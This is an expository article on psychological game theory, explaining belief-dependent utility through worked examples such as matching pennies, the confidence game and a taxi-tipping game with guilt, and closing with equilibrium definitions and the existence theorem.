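# Psychological games, in which payoffs depend on players' beliefs

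## What role do beliefs play in an ordinary game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends partly on what others do. Economists use it to model auctions, bargaining and competition between firms, and philosophers use it as an extension of the theory of rational choice. In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti pioneered the study of psychological games, in which a player's utility can itself depend on beliefs. Beliefs also matter in ordinary games, but only in one narrow way.

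### Rules, money and utility

A game form is the rules of a game without the players' preferences. It specifies the players, their possible actions and the material result of each combination of actions. In *Game Theory*, Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025) use the example of a seller who can ask one euro or two for an object, and a buyer who can accept or refuse. The game form specifies who ends up with the object and who with the money, but not how much either of them wants the object.

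A player's material payoff is what the player receives, usually money. Utility is a number that represents how much the player values an outcome. Many textbooks use "payoff" for both, which does no harm as long as players care only about money. In *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) use "payoff" only for the material result, because their players also care about other things. A game consists of a game form and a utility function for each player.

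Utilities also reflect a player's attitude to risk. If a player assigns three outcomes utilities of 10, 9 and 0, the player prefers getting the middle outcome for certain to a gamble between the best and the worst whenever the chance of the best is below 90%. With utilities of 10, 1 and 0, the player ranks the outcomes in the same order but prefers the certain middle outcome only when the chance of the best is below 10%.

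The buyer in the example hears the price before answering, so the buyer's strategy must include an answer to each price. "Accept one euro, refuse two" is one strategy, and there are three others. If we treat every player as choosing a whole strategy in advance, we get a normal-form game, which consists of the players, their strategies and a utility for each player at each combination of strategies. A two-player game in this form can be written as a table.

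Matching pennies is the standard small example. Two players each lay down a coin without seeing the other's. If the coins match, player 1 wins a dollar from player 2, and if they differ, player 2 wins a dollar from player 1. Let winning a dollar have utility 1 and losing one have utility −1. The first number in each cell is player 1's utility and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
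|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A pure strategy is a definite choice, here Heads or Tails. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over definite choices, such as Heads with probability 0.6 and Tails with probability 0.4.

### Beliefs as weights

Player 1 cannot see the other coin and has to act on a belief about it. Write q for the probability that player 1 gives to player 2 choosing Heads. Heads then has an expected utility of q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−1), which is 2q − 1, and Tails has an expected utility of 1 − 2q. In general, a player who considers an action a, and who gives probability p(b) to each action b of the opponent, computes

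EU(a) = Σ p(b) · u(a, b)

where the sum runs over all the opponent's actions and u(a, b) is the player's number in the relevant cell of the table. A best reply is a strategy that gives the player the highest expected utility, given the player's beliefs. If q is 0.7, Heads is worth 0.4 and Tails −0.4, so Heads is the best reply. If q is 0.3, it is Tails.

So player 1's best choice depends on the belief, but the belief enters the formula only through the weights p(b). The utilities u(a, b) are the same whatever player 1 believes. A win is worth 1 whether player 1 was sure of it or completely surprised by it. Expected utility is therefore linear in the probabilities, so each increase of 0.1 in q adds 0.2 to the value of Heads and subtracts 0.2 from the value of Tails, whatever the starting value of q.

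Linearity is an assumption about people, and some evidence contradicts it even when there is no opponent. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, describes a well-known pair of choices. The first is between $2 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $10 million, an 89 percent chance of $2 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 percent chance of $2 million and a 10 percent chance of $10 million. A significant share of experimental subjects choose the certain $2 million in the first case and the gamble on $10 million in the second, and no fixed utilities for the three sums can produce both answers. The sums were hypothetical, and such violations are rare in experiments with small real stakes. Most models in game theory keep the assumption.

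Expected utility is also linear in a player's own mixing probabilities. If player 1 plays each action a with probability m(a), the expected utility of the mixture is Σ m(a) · EU(a), a weighted average of the pure strategies' expected utilities. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called such functions "polylinear forms in the probabilities", meaning they are linear in each player's probabilities when the other players' probabilities are fixed.

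The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the expected payoffs of the actions in it, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Whatever a player believes, some pure strategy is therefore a best reply, and a genuine mixture is never the only best reply. The average equals the largest of these payoffs only if every action played with positive probability has that same expected payoff. So a player for whom a mixture is a best reply must be indifferent between all the actions in it. Game theorists call this the indifference condition.

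### Why exactly one half?

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. In Battigalli and colleagues' equivalent description, each player has correct beliefs about the others' strategies and chooses a best reply to those beliefs.

Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies. In each of the four outcomes, one player loses a dollar and would have won one by turning the coin over. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses Heads with probability one half. Against an opponent who does this, Heads and Tails both have an expected payoff of 0, so every strategy is a best reply, including the half-and-half mixture.

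Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. The proof relies on linearity, so it assumes that no player minds mixing in itself. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example that violates this assumption, in which a player of Rock–Paper–Scissors would rather lose than randomise. With such players, the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

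In the equilibrium of matching pennies, player 2 chooses Heads half the time, which leaves player 1 indifferent between Heads and Tails. Why, then, should player 1 mix at one half, instead of playing Heads 60 percent of the time, or always?

If player 2 mixes evenly, player 1 expects exactly 0 from either Heads or Tails, and so has no reason based on their own utility to prefer one half to 60 percent Heads. But against 60 percent Heads, player 2 expects 0.2 from Tails and −0.2 from Heads, and so will always choose Tails. Player 1's best reply to certain Tails is certain Tails, player 2's best reply to that is certain Heads, and the best replies continue to cycle. Player 2 is indifferent only when player 1 plays Heads with probability exactly one half, and player 2 must be indifferent to keep mixing in the way that leaves player 1 indifferent. In equilibrium, each player's probability is the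 one that makes the other player indifferent.

*Mixed Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2026) gives an example in which this leads to a surprising prediction. Many house owners and many thieves are randomly paired. An owner can pay c to switch on an alarm that protects goods worth V. A thief who breaks in gets V/2 if the alarm is off and faces an expected penalty of P/2 if it is on. Thieves are indifferent when the share of owners with alarms is V/(V + P), and owners are indifferent when the share of thieves who attempt a burglary is c/V. If the goods are worth 1,000, an alarm costs 100 and P is 1,000, then in equilibrium half the owners switch on their alarms and a tenth of the thieves attempt a burglary. If P triples, the share of owners with alarms drops to a quarter, but the share of thieves who attempt a burglary stays at a tenth, because it depends only on the owners' costs and losses.

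In each period of this story, a few owners and thieves look at last period's figures and switch if they would do better by switching. The equilibrium is the pair of shares at which nobody has a reason to switch. Nobody randomises, and nobody aims at those shares. As Battigalli remarks, a player "could not care less" about satisfying the other side's indifference condition.

### What a mixed strategy describes

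When two people meet once, there is no population whose shares the probabilities could describe. Game theorists interpret the probabilities in two other ways.

On the older interpretation of mixed strategies, a player deliberately randomises, for instance by tossing a coin to choose an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) traces a classic defence of randomising to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, who argued that a player who chooses at random gives the opponent nothing to predict. This makes good sense in matching pennies, where a predictable player loses.

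Randomizing makes less sense when the players want the same thing. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, hope to meet at one of two parties, and neither knows where the other will go. (The example is from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, which uses "you" instead of Ann.) Meeting at party A is worth 3 to each of them, meeting at party B is worth 2, and missing each other is worth 0. Both going to A is an equilibrium, and so is both going to B. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each goes to B with probability 3/5. Each then has an expected utility of 1.2, which is worse than meeting at either party. It is hard to see why Ann or Bob would randomize, since each would be glad for the other to know their choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection with a very similar game.

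On the other reading, each player makes a definite choice rather than randomising, and the probabilities in player 1's mixed strategy describe player 2's uncertainty about that choice. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, call this uncertainty a conjecture. They show that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the utilities in the table, knows that the other is rational (in the sense of choosing a best reply to his or her own beliefs) and knows the other's conjecture. With three or more players, the theorem needs stronger assumptions about what the players know and where their beliefs come from.

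In a game with two players, suppose that player 2's conjecture gives positive probability to player 1 choosing Heads. Player 2 knows that player 1 is rational and knows what player 1 believes, so Heads must be a best reply to what player 1 believes. The same goes for Tails, and for player 1's conjecture about player 2. Every action with positive probability is then a best reply to the other conjecture, which is all an equilibrium requires. In matching pennies, suppose player 2 thought player 1 was 60 percent likely to choose Heads, and player 1 knew it. Player 1 would be certain that player 2 would choose Tails, and would choose Tails too. Player 2, knowing this, could not still think Heads 60 percent likely.

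This largely removes the puzzle about one half, because player 1 no longer has to mix at all. Player 1 chooses one side of the coin for whatever reason, and the one half is the probability player 2 assigns to each side.

This requires the players to know each other's probabilities, which is a demanding assumption when they choose at the same moment. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. They add that they do not want to make too much of the example, which seems right, because it shows that such knowledge is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

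### Beliefs about beliefs

The car buyer has a belief about a belief, and such beliefs are common in psychological games. A first-order belief consists of a player's probabilities for what players will do. A second-order belief consists of a player's probabilities for other players' first-order beliefs. Third-order and higher beliefs are defined in the same way.

Ann's first-order belief is her probability that Bob will go to party B. To form it, she has to think about how things look to Bob. If Bob gives probability x to Ann going to B, then B is worth 2x to him and A is worth 3(1 − x), so he will choose B if x is more than 0.6. Ann therefore needs to estimate how likely it is that Bob is more than 60 percent confident that she will go to B. That estimate is part of her second-order belief. Bob's confidence depends in turn on how confident he thinks Ann is that he will go to B, and nothing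 in the table ends this regress.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Bob's confidence is above 0.6. She then gives probability 0.7 to Bob going to B, which makes B worth 1.4 to her and A worth 0.9, so she goes to B. In an ordinary game, Bob's expectations matter to Ann only as evidence about where he will be, so her second-order belief affects her choice only through the 0.7. If she had got the same 0.7 from knowing that Bob likes the music at B, her expected utilities would have been the same, whatever she thought Bob expected of her. If a mutual friend told her that Bob was already at B, she would no longer need to consider what he expected.

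## What changes when utility depends on a belief as well as on actions?

In the party example, Ann could stop thinking about Bob's expectations once she knew where he was. Suppose she also dislikes disappointing him. Then even after she learns that Bob is at party B, staying away feels worse if he was counting on her to come. Bob's belief now affects how much she values the outcome itself.

Let z stand for everything the players do in a game. An ordinary utility function assigns a number u(z) to each z. A belief-dependent utility function assigns a number u(z, μ) to z together with one or more beliefs μ, so the number can change with someone's beliefs even when everyone's actions stay the same. A psychological game is a game form in which at least one player has belief-dependent utility. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) compares this definition with that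 of a normal-form game. The two have the same players, actions and mixed strategies, and differ only in the extra input to the utility function.

In Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti's 1989 version, μ is everything a player believes before play begins: first-order beliefs, second-order beliefs and so on without end. The levels must agree, so if Ann's second-order belief covers both where Bob will go and what he expects of her, the part about where he will go must match her first-order belief.

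Most applications use only one or two levels of belief, but some need every level. Suppose Ann and Bob each feel guilt and also care a little about the other's overall utility. Ann's utility then includes a fraction of Bob's, which includes a fraction of Ann's, and so on. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) shows that each step brings in a higher level of belief with a smaller weight.

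Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Information dependent games* (1988) was a forerunner of the 1989 paper. They used a version of the surprise test paradox to prove that "common sense cannot be common knowledge", and introduced information-dependent games as a by-product. In their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg credit the 1988 paper with anticipating some themes that later literature developed in more depth.

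### Whose belief is it?

A player's utility may depend on the player's own belief. Kwiatkowska and colleagues work through the confidence game, an example from the 1989 paper. Player 1 submits a proposal, which goes at random to player 2 or player 3, who accepts or rejects it. Player 1 wants the proposal accepted, but how good or bad the answer feels depends on how confident player 1 was. If q is the probability that player 1 gave to acceptance, acceptance is worth 1 + 2q and rejection is worth −8q. Rejection is therefore worth −0.8 to a player 1 who thought acceptance 10 percent likely, and −7.2 to one who thought it 90 percent likely.

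A player's utility may also depend on another player's belief. *Language-based Games* (2013) has an example in which Bob wants his marriage proposal to surprise Alice. Whether it does depends on what she expected, so his utility has to depend on her belief.

Utility can also depend on a belief about another player's belief. In the confidence game, player 2 is more willing to accept player 1's proposal if player 1 seems confident. Accepting is worth six times player 2's estimate of q, player 1's confidence, and rejecting is worth 1, so player 2 accepts if the estimate is above 1/6. Player 1's actual confidence affects this choice only through player 2's estimate of it.

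In the 1989 framework, a player's utility could depend on that player's own beliefs but not on other players' beliefs, so Bob's wish to surprise Alice would have to depend on his belief about what she expects. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2009 framework allows other players' beliefs as well. The choice between the two makes limited difference, because Bob can't observe Alice's belief and has to act on his estimate of it either way. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that a utility containing other players' beliefs can always be replaced by one containing only the player's own, without changing any best reply. They see an advantage in including Alice's belief directly, since this separates what Bob cares about from what he has to guess.

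A player's belief about his or her own future choice can enter too, and it creates difficulties of its own.

### When does a player's own expectation matter?

Suppose a player faces an opponent who will choose L or R, and let p be the player's probability for L. Suppose also that some action A is worth p to the player, whatever the opponent then does. This utility is belief-dependent by definition. But consider an ordinary player for whom A has utility 1 if the opponent chooses L and 0 if the opponent chooses R. That player's expected utility from A is

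p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

The two players value A equally at every belief. If each of their other actions is also worth the same to both, they will always choose alike and differ only in the utility they end up with. For example, if p was 0.3 and the opponent chooses L, one gets 0.3 and the other gets 1.

If A is worth p², no ordinary payoff table can represent it, because an action's expected utility in an ordinary game is always linear in p. A table with x at L and y at R gives A an expected utility of px + (1 − p)y. Matching p² at p = 0 requires y = 0, and matching it at p = 1 requires x = 1. At p = 0.5, that table gives A an expected utility of 0.5, but A is worth only 0.25.

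Making utility depend on the player's own expectation therefore matters only where expected utility is not linear in p. Even then, it may not change what the player does. If the alternative to A is worth a certain 0.25, the player chooses A when p is above 0.5. An ordinary player with utilities of 1 and 0 for A, and a certain 0.5 for the alternative, does the same.

Some choices cannot come from any ordinary table. Let A be worth 16p², and let a second action B have ordinary utilities of 13 at L and −3 at R, so its expected utility is 16p − 3.

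| p | A is worth | B is worth | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | A |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | B |
| 1 | 16 | 13 | A |

The player prefers A when p is below 1/4 or above 3/4, and prefers B in between. In an ordinary game, the difference between the two expected utilities is a straight line in p, so it can change sign only once, and a player who prefers A at both ends must also prefer it in the middle.

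What has to be linear is the expected utility, after the player has weighted the outcomes. In the confidence game, 1 + 2q and −8q are each linear in q, but player 1's expected utility is

q(1 + 2q) + (1 − q)(−8q) = 10q² − 7q

because q appears twice, once as a weight and once inside the utility. This is 0 when player 1 is sure of rejection and 3 when player 1 is sure of acceptance. At q = 0.5 it is −1, far below the midpoint of 1.5. Player 1 has no choice to make in this game, so here the curve describes how player 1 feels and does not alter what player 1 does.

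Regret can alter a choice in this way. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) considers a choice between a safe option that pays 1 and a gamble that pays 2 if things go well and 0 if they go badly. The player's utility is the money received minus a multiple of regret. Regret is the difference between what the best option would have paid, given the player's beliefs afterwards, and what the player got. Let p be the probability that things go well, and let the multiple be 2.

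If the player always finds out how things went, each outcome has a fixed amount of regret. The gamble is worth 2 if things went well and −2 if they went badly, and the safe option is worth −1 and 1 respectively. These numbers form an ordinary payoff table. At p = 0.6 the gamble has an expected utility of 0.4 and the safe option −0.2, so the player gambles.

If a player who takes the safe option never finds out how the gamble would have turned out, they can only regret missing its average payoff, 2p. Regret is then 2p − 1 when p is above one half, and zero otherwise. At p = 0.6 the safe option is worth 1 − 2 · 0.2 = 0.6, which now beats the gamble's 0.4. The safe option's value stays at 1 until p reaches one half and then falls, and no payoff table can reproduce that bend. In this example p is the known probability of a chance event, but the arithmetic would be the same if p were a guess about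 an opponent.

### The tipping game

A player's choice can also depend on what somebody else expects, even if that person never acts. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey, a passenger called Tipper takes a taxi in a foreign country. She has M in her wallet and chooses a tip t, a whole number from 0 to M. The driver is not an active player, meaning that he has no choice to make, and the two will not meet again. Tipper's material payoff is M − t and the driver's is t. Tipper feels guilty if she gives the driver less than he expects, so her utility is

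(M − t) − θ · max(τ − t, 0)

Here τ is the tip the driver expects, and θ is the guilt Tipper feels for each unit she tips below τ. If she tips τ or more, the second term is zero.

Let M = 10 and θ = 2, and compare a driver who expects 2 with a driver who expects 5.

| Tip | Tipper keeps | Utility if τ = 2 | Utility if τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | **8** | 2 |
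| 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Tipper's best tip is 2 in one case and 5 in the other. Below τ, each extra unit she tips costs her 1 and reduces her guilt by θ. Above τ, each extra unit still costs her 1 but doesn't reduce her guilt. If θ is greater than 1, she gives what the driver expects. If θ is less than 1, she gives nothing, and if θ is exactly 1, she is indifferent between all tips from 0 to τ.

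The material payoffs are the same in both cases. A tip of 2 leaves Tipper with 8 and the driver with 2, whatever he expected. An ordinary utility function could make Tipper generous, for instance by putting weight on the driver's income, but her best tip would then be the same for both drivers. She also cannot be using the driver's expectation to predict what he will do, as Ann used Bob's, because the driver does nothing.

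Tipper has to guess τ. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the driver expects 5 and a 40 percent chance that he expects 2. A tip of 5 is worth 5 to her in either case. A tip of 2 is worth 2 if he expects 5 and 8 if he expects 2, which averages 4.4. Tips of 3 and 4 average 4.6 and 4.8, so she gives 5. In general, she should add another unit whenever the probability that the driver expects more than she is giving exceeds 1/θ.

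In their 2009 paper, Battigalli and Dufwenberg wrote nearly the same utility, but with Tipper's average guess about τ in place of τ. With the probabilities above, her average guess is 3.8, and the best whole-number tip under that formula is 4. The two formulas agree if Tipper is sure what the driver expects, but they can disagree if she is not. To write a utility in terms of her own beliefs that always leads to the same choices as the original, one has to calculate her guilt for each possible τ and then average the results.

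In the model, every expectation is also equally binding. If the driver expects all 10, Tipper hands it over. Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge that a real passenger might find such a driver obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. They left this reaction out to keep the model simple. The omission seems serious for large values of τ, but it hardly affects the comparison between 2 and 5.

### How is this different from incomplete information?

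Game theorists already had a way to let beliefs affect utility before 1989. In a game of incomplete information, the players do not all know some fact that affects their utilities, such as an opponent's strength or how much a rival bidder values a painting. In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse such games by giving each player a "type", which describes what the player knows and believes about these facts and about other players' types. Economists call the result a Bayesian game.

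Utility in a Bayesian game can depend on what another player believes. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2020) gives the example of a student who has no idea of the answer to a teacher's yes-or-no question and can guess or pass. Passing is worth −2 and a correct guess is worth 5. A wrong guess is worth −5 if a classmate is equally ignorant, but −15 if the classmate knows the answer, because that is more embarrassing. With even odds of being right, guessing has an expected utility of 0 in front of the ignorant classmate and −5 in front of the knowledgeable one, so the student guesses in the first case and passes in the second.

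This fits into a Bayesian game because the classmate's belief is about a fixed fact, the right answer. Bjorndahl and colleagues contrast it with a player who wants to surprise an opponent by choosing the action the opponent does not expect. There, the opponent's belief is about the player's action. Types in a Bayesian game encode beliefs about the unknown facts, which do not include actions.

Adding the actions to the list of facts causes a problem when we look for an equilibrium of a Bayesian game. We have to ask whether a player of a given type would do better with a different action, but if the type already fixes the action, there is no different action to consider. Bjorndahl and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing the action a player intends from the action the player takes.

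The taxi ride shows why it matters what the belief is about. Suppose first that the driver grew up in a city where everyone tips 5, so he expects 5 from every passenger. Tipper may not know this, but his expectation is the same whatever she does. A Bayesian game can represent her uncertainty with one type of driver for each expectation. If θ falls from 2 to 0.5, Tipper gives nothing and feels some guilt, so her utility is 10 − 0.5 · 5 = 7.5.

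Suppose instead that the driver bases his expectation on what he knows about Tipper, including her θ. When θ is 0.5, Tipper's best tip is 0 whatever he expects. He knows this, so he expects 0. Tipper still gives nothing, but she feels no guilt, and her utility is 10. The change in θ has changed the driver's expectation, and therefore Tipper's utility from a tip of 0.

Economists call a quantity exogenous if they take it as given in a model and endogenous if they use the model to explain it. As Battigalli and Dufwenberg noted in 2009, beliefs about abilities or tastes are as exogenous as the abilities and tastes themselves, while beliefs about strategies are endogenous. Utilities in a psychological game depend on beliefs about behaviour, so economists cannot write down all the utilities before looking for the best replies. They have to predict the beliefs and the behaviour together, and more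 than one tip may be consistent with the expectation that leads to it.

Some situations combine the two kinds of belief. In another of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, Eva is unemployed, and her neighbour Fred, whose taxes pay for her benefits, watches how hard she looks for work. Only Eva knows how talented she is. She wants Fred's respect, and he thinks less of her if he concludes that she could have found a job by trying harder. Her talent is a fixed fact, so Fred's initial belief about it could belong to an ordinary Bayesian game. But Eva cares about what he believes after watching her, which depends on how hard he thinks talented and untalented people would try. His final belief about her talent therefore rests on a belief about behaviour, so her utility is belief-dependent in the same way as Tipper's.

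## What counts as an equilibrium, and does one always exist?

In 1989, Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti defined an equilibrium of a psychological game as a combination of strategies and beliefs in which the beliefs are correct and each player's strategy is optimal given those beliefs. The definition includes beliefs because economists have to predict them together with behaviour in such a game.

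### Matching beliefs to strategies

A Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game requires correct beliefs only about strategies, but an equilibrium of a psychological game also requires correct beliefs about beliefs.

Let σ stand for a combination of mixed strategies, with σᵢ for player i's strategy and σ₋ᵢ for everyone else's. Let bᵢ stand for all of player i's beliefs, from the first order upwards, and let uᵢ(bᵢ, σ) be player i's expected utility when i holds those beliefs and the players use σ. De Marco, Romaniello and Roviello (2021), in *Psychological Nash Equilibria under Ambiguity*, restate the 1989 definition in this notation. A psychological Nash equilibrium is a pair (b\*, σ\*) that meets two conditions for every player i:

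1. bᵢ\* = βᵢ(σ\*)
2. uᵢ(bᵢ\*, σ\*) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ\*, (σᵢ, σ\*₋ᵢ)) for every strategy σᵢ that player i could use instead

βᵢ(σ\*) stands for the beliefs of a player who is certain that the others use σ\*₋ᵢ, certain that they are certain of everyone else's part in σ\*, and so on at every level. The first condition is that beliefs of every order match the strategies. The second is that each strategy is a best reply, given those beliefs.

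The first condition makes an infinite hierarchy of beliefs manageable. Without it, the driver could have any probability distribution over tips, Tipper could have any distribution over the driver's possible distributions, and each further level would be more complicated than the last. In equilibrium, if Tipper's strategy is to give 5, the driver is certain of 5, Tipper is certain that the driver is certain of 5, and every higher level repeats the same number. If a player mixes, every level repeats the mixing probability instead. The whole hierarchy is therefore a function of σ.

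A player can choose a best reply to mistaken beliefs. Suppose the driver expects a tip of 5, but Tipper is certain that he expects 2, and so gives 2. Her tip is a best reply to her belief, but this is not an equilibrium, because he is wrong about the tip and she is wrong about his expectation.

### Finding the equilibria

To find out whether a strategy combination σ is an equilibrium, we assume that everybody expects it and insert the corresponding beliefs β(σ) into the utility functions. With the beliefs fixed, each utility depends only on what the players do, so we have an ordinary normal-form game. If σ is a Nash equilibrium of that game, then σ and its beliefs are a psychological Nash equilibrium of the original one.

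De Marco and colleagues express this with a function of two combinations of strategies:

wᵢ(σ, ρ) = uᵢ(βᵢ(σ), ρ)

Here σ is what everyone expects and ρ is what the players actually do. In an equilibrium the two are the same, and no player i can raise wᵢ by changing only their own part of ρ. Each candidate σ defines an ordinary game. Any other Nash equilibrium of that game doesn't count, because players who expected it would have different beliefs and hence different utilities.

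A little algebra can cover all of the infinitely many mixed strategies. In the confidence game, player 3 always prefers to reject the proposal. Let x be the probability that player 2 accepts it. Players 2 and 3 are equally likely to receive the proposal, so if player 1 knows x, player 1's confidence q is x/2. Player 2's payoff is then 6q = 3x from accepting and 1 from rejecting.

| Candidate x | Player 1's confidence | Accepting is worth | Rejecting is worth | Is x a best reply? |
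|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | No, player 2 should always reject |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | Yes, the two are equally good |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1 | No, player 2 should always accept |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

Kwiatkowska and colleagues show that the only equilibria are x = 0, x = 1/3 and x = 1. Player 1's expected utility is 0 in the first, −8/9 in the second and −1 in the third. Player 1 does best when there is no hope, because player 3 will reject the proposal anyway and a rejection hurts more the more confident player 1 was.

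In the middle equilibrium, player 2's own probability leaves player 2 indifferent, because it determines player 1's confidence, which player 2 cares about. In the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, by contrast, each player's probability leaves the *other* player indifferent. If player 2 thought player 1's confidence was even slightly above 1/6, player 2 would accept every time.

### Why the driver's belief stays fixed

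The same beliefs bᵢ\* appear on both sides of the inequality in the second condition. When we check whether a player could do better with another strategy, we change the strategy and keep everyone's beliefs fixed.

In the tipping game with M = 10 and θ = 2, suppose Tipper is going to give k, where k is any whole number from 0 to 10. The driver then expects k. Since θ is above 1, her best tip is the one he expects, so every one of these tips is an equilibrium.

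We must find Tipper's best tip before setting τ = t, the equilibrium condition that the driver expects exactly what he gets. Substituting t for τ in Tipper's utility first gives a different answer, because the guilt term disappears and leaves 10 − t, which is highest at t = 0. The table compares the two calculations for the candidate k = 5.

| Tip | Utility if the driver expected 5 | Utility if his expectation moved with the tip |
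|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **10** |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | **5** | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column is wrong for this game because the driver formed his expectation before Tipper gave her tip. If he expected 5, a tip of 4 doesn't change that expectation. The equality τ = t holds in equilibrium, but we must impose it only after comparing the tips. The right-hand column would suit a different game, in which Tipper announced her tip at the start of the ride and the driver adjusted his expectation before he could feel let down.

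Bjorndahl and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing between intended and actual strategies. Other players' beliefs are about what a player intends. In equilibrium, players do what they intended, but a player considering a deviation compares different actions while holding fixed the intention and others' beliefs about it. An equilibrium is then a set of intentions that nobody would want to depart from, even if everybody knew them.

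Tipper's utility in the equilibrium with tip k is 10 − k. She would prefer the driver to expect nothing, but she cannot lower the driver's expectation by giving nothing. In an ordinary game with only one active player, every equilibrium gives that player the highest utility available. Tipper is the only active player here, yet her equilibrium utility can be anything from 0 to 10.

In some equilibria, the average tip falls between whole numbers. If the driver's average expectation is 2.5, a tip of 2 is worth 8 − 2 · 0.5 = 7 to Tipper, and a tip of 3 is also worth 7. Giving 2 or 3 with equal probability is therefore a best reply, and it produces the expected average of 2.5. When θ is below 1, only a tip of 0 is an equilibrium.

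So for θ = 2 the model predicts that Tipper will give what the driver expects, but not how much that is. Some outside fact, such as a local custom, has to settle the amount. This weakens one of the usual arguments for assuming equilibrium. According to Battigalli and Dufwenberg, the classical interpretation treats equilibrium beliefs as the result of reasoning that all intelligent players can reproduce. But Tipper and the driver could both reason perfectly and still have no way to choose between 2 and 5. Battigalli and Dufwenberg warn that multiple equilibria may be a bigger problem in psychological games than in ordinary games, and that assuming equilibrium "may be assuming too much".

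### The existence theorem

Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti proved that a psychological game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one psychological Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, if every player's utility is continuous in beliefs. Continuity means that a small enough change in beliefs changes utility only slightly.

With infinitely many levels of belief, we also need to define a small change. Mathematicians treat two hierarchies as close if they nearly agree on all levels up to some high one, even if they differ widely above it. Continuity therefore implies that very high levels can make only a small difference to payoffs. Ann and Bob's mutual altruism meets this condition, because each further level of belief has a smaller weight.

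De Marco and colleagues prove a more general theorem that includes the 1989 result. In the 1989 case, the proof runs as follows.

1. Consider the set of all combinations of mixed strategies σ. This set is closed and bounded, and it is convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members.
2. For each σ, work out the beliefs β(σ). A small change in σ changes every level of belief only slightly. **Because utility is continuous in beliefs**, wᵢ(σ, ρ) also changes only slightly.
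3. For each σ, let BR(σ) be the set of combinations in which every player chooses a best reply to σ₋ᵢ, given the beliefs β(σ). With the beliefs fixed, expected utility is linear in a player's own mixing probabilities. So there is always at least one best reply, and any mixture of best replies is a best reply too. This step does not use continuity in beliefs.
4. Take a sequence of combinations that approaches σ, and a sequence of best replies to them that approaches ρ. Then ρ must belong to BR(σ). If it did not, some player would have a strategy that did better than ρᵢ by a definite margin when everyone expected σ. **By the continuity in step 2**, the same strategy would also do better than the best replies late in the sequence, which is impossible.
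5. A theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that, under these conditions, some σ\* belongs to BR(σ\*). Every player's part of σ\* is then a best reply to the rest of σ\*, given beliefs that match σ\*. This is a psychological Nash equilibrium.

Nash used Kakutani's theorem in the same way in his 1950 paper. In a psychological game, σ describes what the other players do, as in Nash's proof, but it also determines the beliefs inside the utility functions. Nash did not have to assume continuity, because expected utility in an ordinary game is a sum of products of probabilities and fixed numbers. For a psychological game, we have to assume it, and this is an assumption about the players' motives.

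### When utility jumps

Suppose someone is choosing between flowers and chocolates as a gift and wants flowers to come as a surprise. Let q be the probability the recipient assigns to getting flowers. Flowers are worth 1 to the giver if q is at most one half, and 0 otherwise. Chocolates are always worth one half.

If q is at most one half, flowers are strictly better, so the giver chooses them for certain. A recipient with matching beliefs would then have q = 1, which is more than one half. If q is more than one half, chocolates are strictly better, and matching beliefs would require q = 0. The giver is never indifferent, so mixing is never optimal. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

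The proof fails at step 4 because the only best reply is chocolates when q is slightly above one half, but flowers when q is exactly one half.

A jump is easy to smooth out. If the value of flowers fell from 1 to 0 along a steep line between q = 0.49 and q = 0.51, the giver would be indifferent at q = 0.5, and choosing each gift half the time would be an equilibrium. Observations of real gift-giving probably couldn't distinguish this slope from a jump. But this equilibrium is not a very convincing prediction, because the giver would clearly prefer one gift as soon as q moved a little away from one half.

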